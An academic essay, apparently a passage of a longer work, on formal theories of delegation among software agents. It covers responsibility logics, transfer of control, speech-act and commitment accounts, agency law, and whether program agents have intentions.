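3. W produces the report. By default, an agent that performs an action is responsible for its performance, so T(W, α). This is only a default because the law, for instance, recognises diminished responsibility.
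4. W has "wholeheartedly satisfied" the instruction, which means roughly that W carried it out by following a strategy for doing so, and not by accident.
5. If y wholeheartedly satisfies x's instruction to take responsibility for α, then x is responsible for y's being responsible for it. So S(P, T(W, α)).
6. By the axiom about acting through another, T(P, α).

P is therefore responsible for the production of a report that W wrote. The crucial step is 5, which connects P's instruction with W's work. Norman and Reed introduce this rule, without deriving it from anything else, so that an agent can reason that issuing an instruction will fulfil its own intention to be responsible for α.

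They extend the derivation to subdelegation by letting the delegatee's strategy be another delegation. Suppose W passes the whole report to Z, and Z produces it. Applying the six steps with W in P's place and Z in W's shows that W is responsible for α. W has then satisfied P's instruction, so P is responsible for α too. If Mara had instructed P, applying the steps again would show that she is responsible as well.

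In the original story, W passes on only part of its task. Let β be reading the receipts and γ filling in the form, and suppose that producing the report consists only of doing both. Z reads the receipts on W's instruction, so W is responsible for β. W fills in the form itself, so it is responsible for γ. By the conjunction axiom, W is responsible for β ∧ γ, which is α. It follows as before that P is responsible for α. By the conjunction axiom again, P is responsible for β, the reading of the receipts, although it has never exchanged a message with Z.

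This last conclusion depends on treating α as β ∧ γ, which is doubtful if the task is open. W could have taken the amounts from Mara's card statement instead. Reading the receipts was therefore one way to produce the report, not part of what "producing the report" means, so the axioms don't make P responsible for the reading. Norman and Reed deliberately leave out any axiom linking actions to their effects and leave that link to a separate model of causes. If Z posts Mara's receipts online while reading them, the logic alone does not connect P with the leak.

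### Forbidding subdelegation

P may have picked W because W writes the best reports, in which case P will not want W to pass the job on. Norman and Reed point out that there is no single action of delegating that P could forbid, since an agent can delegate by an order, a request or even a hint. They forbid an outcome instead. The content of P's instruction becomes

T(W, α) ∧ ∀z ¬S(W, T(z, α))

where z stands for any agent other than W. In words, W is to be responsible for α, and W is not to be responsible for any other agent's being responsible for α. The formula does not require that W be the only agent working on a report. Mara's assistant may have asked Z for one last week, and W can still obey, because Z's responsibility is not W's doing.

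The formula mentions only α, so it allows W to hand over the receipts but not the whole report. To exclude Z entirely, P would have to add a similar clause for every part of the job, including reading the receipts.

Because of the success axiom, the formula also forbids only successful subdelegation. Suppose W passes the whole report to Z, and Z crashes before finishing it. Nobody has performed α, so T(Z, α) is false, and therefore so is S(W, T(Z, α)). W has failed to produce the report but has technically respected the ban. This is the wrong result if P wanted to keep the receipts confidential, because Z has seen them. A better clause would forbid W to give Z the instruction, whether or not Z succeeds.

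P can also require subdelegation. Norman and Reed give the example of a customer who is unhappy with some plastering and tells the builder to find someone who can do it properly. The content of that instruction is ∃z S(y, T(z, α)), where y is the builder.

### The consultant and the patient

A delegator often assigns a task now for another agent to do later, so the logic also needs a way to talk about the future. In Norman and Reed's notation, F A means that A is true at some point in some possible future. This is weaker than saying that A will be true.

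They test their axioms on the mental health consultant. Let c be the consultant and p the patient, let H mean that the patient is at home, and let M mean that his family is murdered. They reason as follows:

1. S(c, F H). By releasing the patient, the consultant is responsible for its being possible that he will be at home.
2. F H ↔ F S(p, M). It is possible that the patient will be at home if and only if it is possible that he will be responsible for the murders.
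3. S(c, F S(p, M)). This follows from lines 1 and 2 by substitution.

What follows about the consultant depends on how the maxim about acting through another extends to the future. There are two candidates:

- **Weak:** S(x, F S(y, A)) → S(x, F A)
- **Strong:** S(x, F S(y, A)) → F S(x, A)

The weak axiom gives S(c, F M), so the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murders. The strong axiom gives F S(c, M), so there is a possible future in which the consultant is responsible for the murders themselves. Norman and Reed think the weak conclusion fits a charge of negligence. That charge would depend partly on whether the consultant knew about the connection in line 2. The strong conclusion would support a charge as grave as murder or manslaughter. They adopt the weak axiom and argue that legal systems do not generally accept the strong one.

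That seems the right choice for the consultant, though the argument has a gap at line 3. The substitution rule applies to sentences that are logically equivalent, or at least equivalent throughout the model, but line 2 is a fact about one patient that could easily have been false. Reaching line 3 properly would require building the connection into the model from the start or adding a rule about what actions cause.

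Applying the same axioms to delegation raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose that on Monday P assigns W a report to be written on Friday. Norman and Reed's formula for this is S(P, F T(W, α)), which has the same form as line 3. From the weak axiom we can infer only that P is responsible for the possibility that someone will produce a report. We would normally also want to conclude that if W writes the report as planned, P will be responsible for it. The strong axiom gives us something close to this, but it also implies that the consultant is a potential murderer. The two cases have the same form, so no axiom that depends only on form can treat them differently.

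This is the strongest objection a defender of the mental-state account can raise. P had the report as a goal, but the consultant did not have the murders as a goal, and a logic without goals cannot express that difference.

Norman and Reed answer this, though not in quite these terms. The nested formula describes a responsibility that delegation produces, but delegation also requires an action that transfers the responsibility. W acquired a task through P's instruction, whereas the consultant gave the patient no instruction and the patient acquired no task. When W finishes on Friday, step 5 of the derivation applies and P becomes responsible for the report. No corresponding step applies after the murders, because the patient had no instruction to satisfy.

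The answer also applies to the consultant who wants the family dead. He gives no instruction either, so he has used the patient without delegating the murders to him. The two consultants still differ greatly in blame, and Norman and Reed expect an account of legal culpability to add facts about knowledge and intent. But they can answer the objection only by appealing to an instruction and the task it creates, because actions and results alone are not enough.

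### When the task fails

If W crashes and nobody produces a report, the success axiom implies that P delegated nothing and that no agent is responsible for the report, in the sense of either S or T. These operators are suited to crediting agents with what they achieved, but after a failure we want to know who was supposed to achieve the result.

Norman and Reed themselves use the word "responsibility" in this other way. They imagine an inquiry into an air crash which concludes that the manufacturers failed to fulfil their responsibility to provide a safe aircraft. If that responsibility were S(m, A), where m stands for the manufacturers and A for the proposition that the aircraft is safe, the success axiom would imply that the aircraft was safe. The responsibility therefore cannot be S.

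Their treatment of groups has the same ambiguity. Suppose P tells two workers, W and V, that at least one of them must produce the report, and let A mean that the report exists. Norman and Reed reject S(W, A) ∨ S(V, A) as the content of this instruction, because if no report appeared, neither worker would have to answer for it. They make each worker responsible for there being at least one who is responsible:

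S(W, S(W, A) ∨ S(V, A)) ∧ S(V, S(W, A) ∨ S(V, A))

This makes sense as an order, since each worker has to produce the report or make sure that the other does. But the formula, like the simpler one, implies A, so both formulas are false if no report appears. P can hold both workers to account only because the formula states what each of them had to do.

The social commitment from step 2 of the derivation solves this problem. SCOMM(P, W, T(W, α)) holds from the moment W receives the instruction, and it doesn't imply that anyone performs α. If W crashes, the commitment still holds and W has not met it. If Mara's request gave P a similar commitment to her, P has not met that commitment either. Social commitment is therefore much closer to task responsibility, and it supports the judgements we want to make about failed tasks.

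The repair relies on a notation for commitments that Norman and Reed borrow from Castelfranchi's earlier work, though they say any other suitable language would do. They give no axioms for it, so the logic does not determine, for example, whether P can cancel W's commitment, or whether P's own commitment to Mara lapses once W has accepted the job. It also seems natural to say that P has delegated the report as soon as W has the commitment, whatever happens next. If so, the commitment does more to define delegation than S(P, T(W, α)) does, because that formula becomes true only when the report is done.

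### Strategies and intentions

Step 4 of the derivation relied on wholehearted satisfaction, which Norman and Reed take from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin's work on commands. A command is satisfied "extensionally" if what it requires happens, for whatever reason. If P tells W to make sure that there is a report, and Mara's assistant happens to write one, the command is extensionally satisfied even though W did nothing. Hamblin wanted a stricter notion that excludes results that happen by accident or would have happened anyway.

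Hamblin defined wholehearted satisfaction of a command in terms of strategies. A strategy assigns the agent a deed at each moment from now on, for every way that events might have gone by then. It is a strategy for a command if the command is satisfied in every possible world where the agent does the deeds that the strategy prescribes. Real agents don't plan in such detail, so Hamblin let them adopt a partial strategy, which is a set of complete strategies that would all satisfy the command. W might be set on having the report ready by Friday without having decided whether to start with the hotel or the flights. An agent wholeheartedly satisfies a command if, at every moment after receiving it, the agent has a partial strategy for it and does one of the deeds that this strategy allows.

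Taken literally, this is too demanding for subdelegation. If W plans to give the whole report to Z, then in some possible worlds W carries out its part and Z does nothing. The plan does not satisfy P's command in those worlds, so it is not a strategy for the command. W would need a fallback, such as writing the report itself if Z has not finished by Thursday. If W can't write reports, it has no fallback, and it can't wholeheartedly satisfy the command even if Z does the job perfectly. Norman and Reed plainly want subdelegation to count, so they should either consider only worlds where Z does as it is told or require a strategy that is likely, rather than certain, to succeed.

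Defining delegation in terms of strategies may bring goals back in. A strategy is only a mathematical object, a list of actions for different circumstances, but the definition requires W to have one. If that meant only that W's actions fit some strategy for satisfying the command, a worker that produced the report by accident would also qualify, because in hindsight its actions fit a plan for producing it. The definition would then no longer distinguish wholehearted from accidental satisfaction.

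Having a strategy must therefore depend on what W would do if things went differently. An engineer could delete the half-finished form and see whether W starts again, or make one receipt unreadable and see whether W looks for the amount elsewhere. These are facts about W's actual and possible behaviour, linked by the result that the behaviour leads to. Many people would call that having a goal, though in a thin sense that doesn't require W to have experiences or to represent P's wishes. This goal belongs to the delegatee, whereas the mental-state account relied mainly on the delegator's goals.

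In Norman and Reed's example, the agent with the report to submit first forms an intention that somebody carry out the task, which explains why it issues an instruction. But none of the rules used in the derivation refers to this intention, so the same conclusion follows without it. If a bug made P send W an instruction that served none of P's purposes, and W carried it out, P would still be responsible for the result. It is less clear whether P would have delegated the task. On a mental-state account, it would not have, whereas Norman and Reed's rules apply to P exactly as if it had meant the instruction.

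Mental states are harder to remove from step 2. Norman and Reed require a suitable context for an instruction to create a commitment, such as P having authority over W and both knowing it. They also count indirect speech as a way of instructing. "We still need a report for the March trip" may be an instruction from a manager but idle conversation from a colleague, and people usually tell which it is partly by considering what the speaker meant. Between programs, fixed message formats can largely remove the need to do this, because a message of a certain type counts as an instruction whatever the sender had in mind.

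The theory is therefore only partly behavioural. An observer can record P's message and W's work, and can test W's strategy by changing W's circumstances. But the observer also has to know who has authority over whom and which messages create commitments. These are facts about norms, which the observer could not learn by watching P and W in isolation.

### Delegation as a transfer of control

The theory in *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) leaves out responsibility as well as mental states. It represents each fact that agents can change as a variable that is either true or false. Exactly one agent controls each variable, meaning that only that agent can choose its value. What an agent or group can bring about depends on which variables it controls.

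To delegate is to give a variable away. Write Give(x, p, y) for x's giving p to y. It is possible only if x controls p. Afterwards y controls p, and x does not unless x and y are the same agent. Nothing else changes, including whether p is true. The central axiom is

Controls(x, p) → ⟨Give(x, p, y)⟩ Controls(y, p)

where the angle brackets mean that the transfer is possible and that what follows them is true afterwards.

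Suppose Mara controls whether the claim is submitted and P controls whether the form is complete. At present, the form is incomplete and the claim has not been submitted. Mara and P can submit a complete form together, but neither can do it alone. If Mara gives P control over submission, P can do it alone. Immediately after the transfer, the claim is still unsubmitted, and Mara can no longer submit it herself.

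This definition is exact, and its conditions concern only what agents can do. A computer can check whether a sequence of transfers will give some agent a particular power. Delegation in this sense also resembles an administrator moving a permission from one account to another.

Longin and Nguyen object that it is unreasonable to reduce delegation to the general notion of empowerment. In Mara's case, P gains the power to submit the claim or leave it unsubmitted, but is not given the task of submitting it, so P violates nothing if P never submits it. The definition also wrongly excludes cases where Mara delegates the submission to P but can still submit the claim herself. Most people who delegate a task keep the ability to do it. Norman and Reed add that the approach does not deal with responsibility, communication, groups of delegatees or tasks that leave open how they are to be done.

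The later version of the theory uses more cautious language. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) replaces the 2005 paper's "delegation programs" with "transfer programs", and contrasts its subject with that of Norman and Reed, whose agents delegate responsibility rather than control. Most of these objections don't apply if the logic is read as a theory of transferring control, since it then doesn't have to explain why P should do anything.

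In the basic logic, any agent that controls a variable can also give it away, so P could pass the submission on to W. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that we may want someone to make a choice for us without letting them hand it to a third party. They suggest recording separately who can set each variable and who can transfer it. Mara could then let P decide whether to submit the claim but keep the power to transfer that decision, so she could also take it back or give it to W. Norman and Reed's formula only prohibits subdelegation, whereas this model makes it impossible for P. But P would still have no task, because nothing in the model requires it to submit the claim.

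## Delegation defined by a public act and the commitments it creates

People usually get a task because somebody tells them to do it, and Longin and Nguyen make this the core of delegation. They treat delegation as a speech act, something a speaker does by speaking, such as promising or ordering. Like requests and orders, it is a directive, a speech act that aims to get the hearer to act.

Their definition has two versions. In both, let x be the delegator, y the delegatee and α the action. The first version is for cases where y may refuse, and it has six conditions:

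- **A.** x intends that y will do α so that some goal comes about.
- **B.** x thinks it possible that y will do α.
- **C.** x intends to communicate to y that x is relying on y to do α.
- **D.** x intends to communicate to y that y has permission to do α.
- **E.** x has the power and authority to give y this permission.
- **F.** Until x performs the act of delegation, y has no permission to do α.

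A car owner who asks a mechanic "Can you repair my car?" meets all six conditions. She intends that he repair it and thinks he might. She wants him to understand that she is counting on him and that he now has her permission to take the engine apart. He needs that permission, and she can give it because the car is hers. The fraudster's other victim, who asked the same mechanic to repair a car she did not own, fails condition E, so on this account she has delegated nothing.

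The second version is for orders. Conditions A to C stay the same, and three new ones replace the rest:

- **D′.** x intends to communicate to y that y now has an obligation to do α.
- **E′.** x has the power and authority to oblige y to do α.
- **F′.** y does not yet have this obligation, but will have it once x has performed the act.

The company president who sends an employee to a press meeting satisfies these conditions. She has the authority to send him, he had no duty to go before she spoke, and he has one afterwards.

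Although Longin and Nguyen call delegation a communicative act, most of these conditions (A to D and D′) describe what the delegator intends or thinks. E, F, E′ and F′ concern who may permit or oblige whom, which depends on public rules and on facts such as who owns the car. None of the conditions concerns the delegatee's mind. The formal definitions add one observable event, the act by which x delegates.

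The formal definitions also omit the goal in condition A, which is the result that x wants. The formula for reliance requires only that x has chosen that y do α at the next step. Because it specifies the next step, it also does not fit a report that P requests on Monday for Friday.

The definition of delegation that may be refused also fails to ensure that the delegate can refuse. In this logic, anyone who is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it. The employee had no permission to attend the meeting until the president sent him, so by obliging him to go she also permitted him to go. By intending to tell him of the obligation, she also intended, as the logic treats intentions, to tell him of the permission. Her order therefore satisfies every clause of the definition, although he may not refuse it. The definition needs a further clause stating that y still has no obligation to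 do α after x has spoken.

### An ambulance and an unwanted summary

Two strangers reach a road accident. One kneels beside the injured driver and says to the other, "Call an ambulance." He nods and takes out his phone. We would naturally say that she has delegated the call to him, and she could complain if he wandered off without calling. But condition F fails, because anyone may call an ambulance and so he already had permission. The version for orders does not apply either, because one bystander has no authority to oblige another.

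The man's nod brought about a normative change at the roadside. He now has to make the call, so the woman can turn to the driver. Longin and Nguyen could say that she has only made a request, since she gave him no new permission, but their conditions don't include the hearer's answer, which made the difference here.

The same omission causes a problem in the garage example. Suppose the mechanic replies that he is fully booked. All six conditions still held when the owner asked him, so she delegated the repair to him even though he turned it down. We would normally say that she tried to delegate it.

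F would be better if it required only that y does not already have the task. It would still imply that when P tells W a second time to finish the form, P delegates nothing new. The definition should also require that y accepts the task, unless y already has a duty to do what x asks.

The next case is a sham assignment. A manager has already bought the quarterly summary from an outside firm, but she assigns it to an employee to keep him too busy to apply for another job. She hopes he will never finish it. He accepts and spends a week on it. She neither relies on him nor intends him to write it, so condition A fails, and by Longin and Nguyen's definition she has not delegated the summary. Yet he had to write it, and she could have disciplined him for ignoring it. If she later claimed that she had never delegated it, he could produce the message in which she assigned it. Someone who makes a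 promise without meaning to keep it has still promised, and the manager's assignment seems similar.

An earlier paper co-written by Longin, *Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin 2006), uses a distinction that deals with this case. It follows the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken in separating the conditions for performing a speech act successfully from the conditions for performing it without defect. To assert that it is raining, a speaker has to express the belief that it is raining. The speaker has to hold that belief only for the assertion to be without defect, so a liar makes a successful but defective assertion. By the same reasoning, the manager's assignment is a successful but defective delegation. The definition would give this result if it no longer required actual reliance, because condition C already covers the reliance that she expresses.

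Suppose instead that the auditors want to see a name beside the summary, and the manager puts the employee's name there after telling him to ignore it. She again does not want him to write the summary, but now he has no task. What she conveyed to him can explain this difference, but her private wishes about the summary cannot, because they are the same in both cases.

Delegation may not require even the intention to communicate. Singh points out in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid, and that pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking. If the manager picks the wrong employee's name from a menu in the firm's task system, that employee can reasonably be said to have the task until the manager withdraws it. Conversation has no such fixed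 rules for what counts as an assignment, so a slip of the tongue need not assign the task.

### Social commitments

The employee, the man at the roadside and a mechanic who says yes all acquire a social commitment, a relation in which a debtor owes something to a creditor. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) define it conditionally, so that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about one thing if another happens. For example, the mechanic may commit to repairing the car by Friday if the owner brings it in on Tuesday. If she never brings it in, he has broken no commitment.

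Singh defines types of message by the commitments that go with them. He adapts an idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that every speaker implicitly makes three claims: that what is said is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in saying it. Others can challenge each claim, and Singh turns each into a commitment. Leaving sincerity aside, his account of a request has two parts. Write C(y, x, p) for "y is committed to x that p", let G be the group within which x and y communicate, and let AF mean "sooner or later, however things go". When x requests p from y:

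- C(y, x, p will come about)
- C(x, G, if x requests p from y, then AF C(y, x, p))

A request from x to y involves two commitments. The first is the one the request is meant to produce. The second is x's own commitment to the group that x is in a position to make this request and have y take it on.

Asking is enough to commit y only if y already has a standing commitment to honour the speaker's requests. If W has such a commitment to P, W is committed to producing the report as soon as P asks. A mechanic normally has no such commitment, so he has to accept first. This gives a simpler account of the difference between Longin and Nguyen's two versions. A request is an order if the person asked already has to do what the speaker asks, within limits, and otherwise it may be refused.

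Singh's account of permission also avoids the problem with condition F. Someone who permits y to do something claims the authority to release y from any commitment not to do it, but y need not have had such a commitment. If Mara tells P that it may open her card statements, forgetting that she said so last month, she has given permission again and made no mistake about what her words mean.

### The argument from checking

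Computer scientists grew more interested in commitments partly because of a dispute over standards. An agent communication language is a fixed set of message types, such as "inform" and "request", that lets programs from different makers work together. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined its message types by what the sender believes and intends, and programs that use them must follow these definitions. Gaudou and colleagues report that under the definitions, an agent may inform another of a claim only if it believes the claim and does not believe that the other already has an opinion about it. A firm whose program receives such a message has no obvious way to check whether the sender met these conditions.

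Critics of mental definitions argued roughly as follows:

1. A standard is of little use unless an outsider can check whether a program complies with it.
2. An outsider cannot check what an arbitrary program believes or intends.
3. So a standard should not define messages by beliefs and intentions.
4. An outsider can observe messages, and public rules determine which commitments those messages create.
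5. So a standard should define messages by commitments.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explains why the second premise is plausible. Suppose the standard allows an agent to inform others that p only if it believes p. This rule is a specification, and computer scientists have methods for proving that a program satisfies a specification. But to use those methods here, they would need a way to tell from a program's code what it believes in the relevant sense, and he thought nobody had one. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) still found no general way to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to arbitrary programs. Singh makes the stronger claim that current theories do not uniquely determine an agent's beliefs and intentions, even for someone who knows every detail of its construction.

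But Wooldridge also showed that some mental vocabulary can be made checkable, by replacing belief with a technical notion of knowledge. A program's local state is its position in its code and the contents of its memory. The program knows p if p is true in every state of the whole system in which its local state is the same. Suppose W sets a marker in its memory to "done" only after the form is complete, and nothing can make the form incomplete again. Then the form is complete in every state in which the marker reads "done", so W knows that it is complete whenever the marker reads "done". An engineer can prove this from the code without asking what W is thinking.

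This works less well for accepting tasks. In Wooldridge's language, an agent that commits to an action before a deadline complies with the standard only if it knows, in this sense, that it will perform the action in time. If W might crash, it misses the deadline in some possible runs, so it does not know that it will finish and may not commit to doing so. Real delegatees accept tasks they might fail to complete, and a standard that forbade this would rule out almost all delegation.

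Huget and Wooldridge (2004) went further for programs written in a language with built-in beliefs and intentions. They used model checking, in which software explores a system's possible states, to test whether these programs comply with the definitions of the messages they send. The second premise is therefore too strong. If Mara's employer runs P, W and Z and has written them in such a language, its engineers may be able to check what the programs "believe". The premise is much more convincing when the programs belong to different firms that will not show each other their code.

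Commitments can also be hard to check. P can easily tell whether W has returned a form by Friday, but whether W was committed to returning it may depend on whether P had the standing to assign it. Singh refers such questions to an external authority in the group. Commitments to be sincere are the hardest to check, because checking them requires evidence about what an agent believes. Singh concludes that they are unusable in open systems, where agents have different owners and designers. The contrast in the argument therefore holds only for some commitments, including those that matter most for whether a task has been done.

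Frank Dignum raises another objection in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*. He says that we can publicly determine which commitments a message creates, but not how the agents will behave, because nothing has fixed the relation between an agent's commitments and its conduct. This is a less serious defect in a definition of delegation than in a theory meant to predict what W will do, since W can have a task and not do it. But P still needs some further reason to rely on W, such as W's record or what W would lose by defaulting. In the same work, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubt that commitments are enough even to describe interactions, and suggest that some interactions also require a notion of institutional power. Delegation is a plausible example, because without Longin and Nguyen's condition E, anyone could give the mechanic permission to take the car apart.

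Chopra and colleagues nevertheless agreed that communication in open systems must rest on social notions rather than mental ones. The nine researchers included Dignum, Jones and Artikis. Several of them, including Singh, had built their own work on commitments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a neutral panel's would be.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about standards, and delegation might still be a mental relation for which commitments are good evidence. A bar may serve only customers who can show proof of age, because staff can check a card, but being over eighteen does not consist in having a card. On the other hand, some things do consist in satisfying a public rule. Under the rules of an auction, raising a hand is the bid itself, not evidence of a mental one. Having a task seems more like having made a bid than like being over eighteen, as the employee with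 the unwanted summary illustrates. Silently counting on someone is more like being over eighteen, because there is a fact about Gabriela's expectations whether or not anyone can check it.

### Whether commitments only express inner states

Longin and Nguyen knew of the demand for publicly observable definitions. They reply that commitments, permissions and obligations are "nothing else than public expression of internal states of affairs", so a theory of delegation has to begin with mental attitudes.

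If "expression" requires that the inner state exist, the sham assignment is a counterexample, because the manager does not rely on the employee, yet the employee acquires an obligation. If an act can express an inner state by convention, whether or not the state exists, the manager does express reliance. But then her actual state of mind plays no part in creating the obligation, which is the public-act view.

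Gaudou and colleagues offer a more careful version of the reply. They call a proposition grounded for a group when the members have publicly expressed and accepted it, whatever they privately think. In their example, one agent privately thinks a colleague is smart but tells a second agent that he is not, and the second agrees. When the colleague joins the conversation, the first agent says the colleague is smart, and everyone accepts it. It is now grounded for the first two agents that the colleague is not smart, and grounded for all three that he is. Their logic allows both to hold consistently. In the sham assignment, it is grounded for the manager and the employee that she is relying on him, although she knows she is not.

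This gives mental notions a role in communication without requiring access to anyone's mind, but it does not produce obligations. Gaudou and colleagues discuss a diner who asks another to pass the salt. On a commitment-based theory, the second diner typically acquires a conditional commitment to pass it, which becomes unconditional if he agrees. Gaudou and colleagues record only that the speaker wants the salt, and deliberately leave open whether the other diner has to do anything. If two people can publicly establish everything each of them wants without settling who must do what, then obligations are more than expressed wants. Deriving obligations from wants takes an additional rule, for example that an employee must do what a manager has made clear she wants done, provided it is within her authority.

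The reply is right that it is hard to explain what a request is without mentioning that people usually make requests because they want something. Singh keeps this connection by including a commitment to be sincere. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* concedes that outsiders generally cannot determine an agent's mental attitudes, but considers theories of commitment insufficiently formalised and understood. That may justify starting with mental attitudes as a method, but it does not show that a delegator must have them.

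### Agency in law

Courts have long had to decide when one person acts for another. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which sets out the prevailing law in the United States, defines the relation in section 1.01. It calls the delegator the principal, and uses "agent" only for a person who acts for a principal. Agency is a fiduciary relationship, meaning roughly that the agent must be loyal to the principal's interests, and it arises when two conditions hold:

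- The principal "manifests assent" to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.
- The agent manifests assent or otherwise consents to act in this way.

The word "manifests" makes the principal's assent depend on what the principal conveys, so an employer who assigns a task as a sham has still manifested assent, whatever the employer privately wants. Unlike Longin and Nguyen's definition, this one requires the agent's consent, so a fully booked mechanic who says no is not the car owner's agent. It does not require that the agent previously lacked permission. The definition isn't purely public, though, because "otherwise consents" seems to allow consent that the agent never expresses.

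Legal agency is also narrower than delegation. If the car owner has no say in how the mechanic works, he may not be under her control in the sense agency requires, but she has still delegated the repair to him. The law of agency also largely concerns dealings with third parties, since an agent can bind the principal to contracts with them. A mechanic may repair a car without dealing with anyone else on the owner's behalf.

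An agent with actual authority can bind the principal. The principal gives this authority expressly or by implication, and implied authority covers whatever is reasonably necessary for the job or normal for the agent's position. An agent can also bind the principal through apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or conduct would lead a reasonable third party to believe that the agent is authorised, even if the principal and the supposed agent have never discussed it. In a 1952 English case, Mr Justice Slade listed three requirements for apparent authority: a representation, reliance on it, and a resulting change of position.

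Suppose Mara's firm makes her its travel manager and prints the title on her business cards, but privately forbids her to spend more than 1,000 euros on any booking. She hires a conference room for 5,000 euros. If a reasonable hotelier would infer from her title that she could do this, and the hotel turned other customers away because of her booking, the firm will probably have to pay. It can then claim its loss from Mara.

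The firm did not delegate this booking to Mara. It had told her not to make it, and she had neither the task nor the permission. Apparent authority lets the hotel treat the firm as if it had delegated the booking, because the hotel could see Mara's title but not the firm's private instruction to her. Apparent authority is therefore poor evidence that looking like a delegatee is enough to be one. The firm's relationship with Mara and its relationship with the hotel each depend on what it conveyed to that party. This fits well with Gaudou and colleagues' idea that a proposition may be grounded for one group and not for another.

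In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick*, the manager of a beerhouse bought cigars against his employers' instructions, from a seller who did not know that the employers existed. The court held the employers liable for the price because managers of that kind usually have authority to buy such things. Critics have attacked the decision heavily. Their criticism is justified if authority has to come from something the principal conveyed, since these employers had conveyed nothing to the seller. The case is a reason not to infer delegation from liability.

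A principal can also ratify what someone did without authority. If Mara's assistant books a hotel that nobody asked him to book, and the firm later accepts the booking, the law treats it as authorised. But it would be strange to say that the firm had delegated the booking to him. He never had the task of making it, and although the firm can authorise the booking afterwards, it cannot give him responsibility for doing a task that is already finished.

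The rules for withdrawing authority are closer to a public-act account of delegation. Under section 208 of India's Contract Act of 1872, ending an agent's authority takes effect for the agent only when the agent learns of it, and for third parties only when they learn of it, so a principal cannot end the authority just by privately changing her mind.

### Whether this is a third account

If we remove actual reliance from Longin and Nguyen's conditions and add acceptance, the result looks much like the start of Norman and Reed's derivation, in which an instruction from an agent with authority creates a commitment. The public-act account may therefore seem to be just a behavioural account with norms added.

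Whether the public-act account is a behavioural account depends partly on what rules are. A raised hand counts as a bid because people at auctions treat it as one, for instance by expecting the bidder to pay. If rules are nothing more than such patterns of treatment, an observer could in principle discover them by watching enough auctions, and the public-act account would be a behavioural account based on the behaviour of a whole community. But many philosophers think that a rule can bind people who regularly ignore it. If they are right, observing people's behaviour at auctions cannot reveal everything that makes a raised hand a bid.

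The accounts still differ on particular cases, whichever view of norms is correct. Suppose W accepts the expenses report and then does nothing. On the behavioural definition reconstructed earlier, P has not delegated the report, because W has not even attempted it. On a public-act account, P delegated it as soon as W accepted, and W is now in breach. The researcher whose paper led another lab to run an experiment satisfies the simple behavioural definition, but on a public-act account she has delegated nothing, because the lab made no commitment to her. The public-act verdict seems better in both cases. The public-act account is therefore a third account, at least of what delegation is, even though much of the evidence for a commitment is behaviour.

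In Mara's chain, each commitment comes from a separate exchange of messages. Z has made no commitment to Mara, so she cannot demand anything from Z. But P's commitment to her does not depend on what happens further down the chain, so P still owes her a report if Z fails.

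## Whether artificial systems have the beliefs and intentions required

A message can commit P to something regardless of P's mental states. On a mental-state account, however, P delegates the expenses report to W only if P wants W to produce it, believes that W can, and intends that W do so. The formula for active delegation adds that P must believe W might not produce the report without P. Since P is a program, it is fair to ask whether it has beliefs or intentions at all.

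None of these conditions mentions consciousness. Falcone and Castelfranchi require a delegator to have goals and beliefs, but not to feel anything. Some philosophers nevertheless think that intention requires consciousness. John Searle's argument starts from the fact that we want things under descriptions. For example, someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Searle held that only the way things seem to the subject, not behaviour or brain wiring, can settle which description is right. He concluded that a state that could never become conscious is not a real desire or intention.

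Theories that treat belief as a bundle of dispositions give another reason for doubt. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that some of these theories include dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act. If believing that W is reliable partly consists in being disposed to feel surprise when W returns a blank form, and P feels nothing, then P lacks part of the belief.

Searle's argument seems to require more precision than delegation needs. Suppose an engineer wonders whether P wants "the March report" or merely "whatever file W sends back". She can have W return February's report and see whether P accepts it. If no such test could separate two descriptions, it is hard to see why delegation should depend on which one P has in mind. Feelings also seem unnecessary for delegation, because even Mara's own beliefs about P matter to it through how she uses them to plan.

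### Three readings of "P intends"

On one reading, an intention is a real state inside the system, which we identify by its causes and effects. P's intention would be a state that Mara's request produces, that combines with P's information about W to produce the instruction, and that keeps P checking for the form until it arrives. A program written in a language with built-in intentions can keep a list labelled "intentions", but the label doesn't show that the items are intentions, since an engineer could rename the list without changing how the program runs. On this reading, the items must have the right causes and effects, and finding out whether they do means altering an item and seeing what P then does.

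The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding reading. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People play chess against computers this way, expecting strong moves without reading the code. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and intentions if this method reliably predicts its behaviour, even if it has no separate inner part for each belief.

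If P is a three-line script that forwards every request to W, Mara learns nothing from the stance that she couldn't learn by reading the script. But P may run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Suppose this P compares workers, chases late ones and changes its plan when the deadline moves. Mara can predict much of this behaviour by assuming that P wants a report by Friday, but hardly any of it from the billions of numbers that make up the model.

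The remaining reading defines intention by what the agent would do in different circumstances. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them.

### The counterfactual definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give an exact version of this idea. They describe the world by variables, such as whether the report exists, and assume that the agent assigns probabilities and utilities to the possible outcomes. Let EU(a) be the utility the agent expects from doing a. Let EU(b, O as under a) be the utility it expects from doing b instead, if the variables in O nevertheless took the values that a would have given them. An agent that does a intends to affect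 O if and only if some set O′, containing O and perhaps other variables, meets two conditions:

1. For at least one alternative b, EU(b, O′ as under a) ≥ EU(a).
2. No smaller set contained in O′ meets condition 1.

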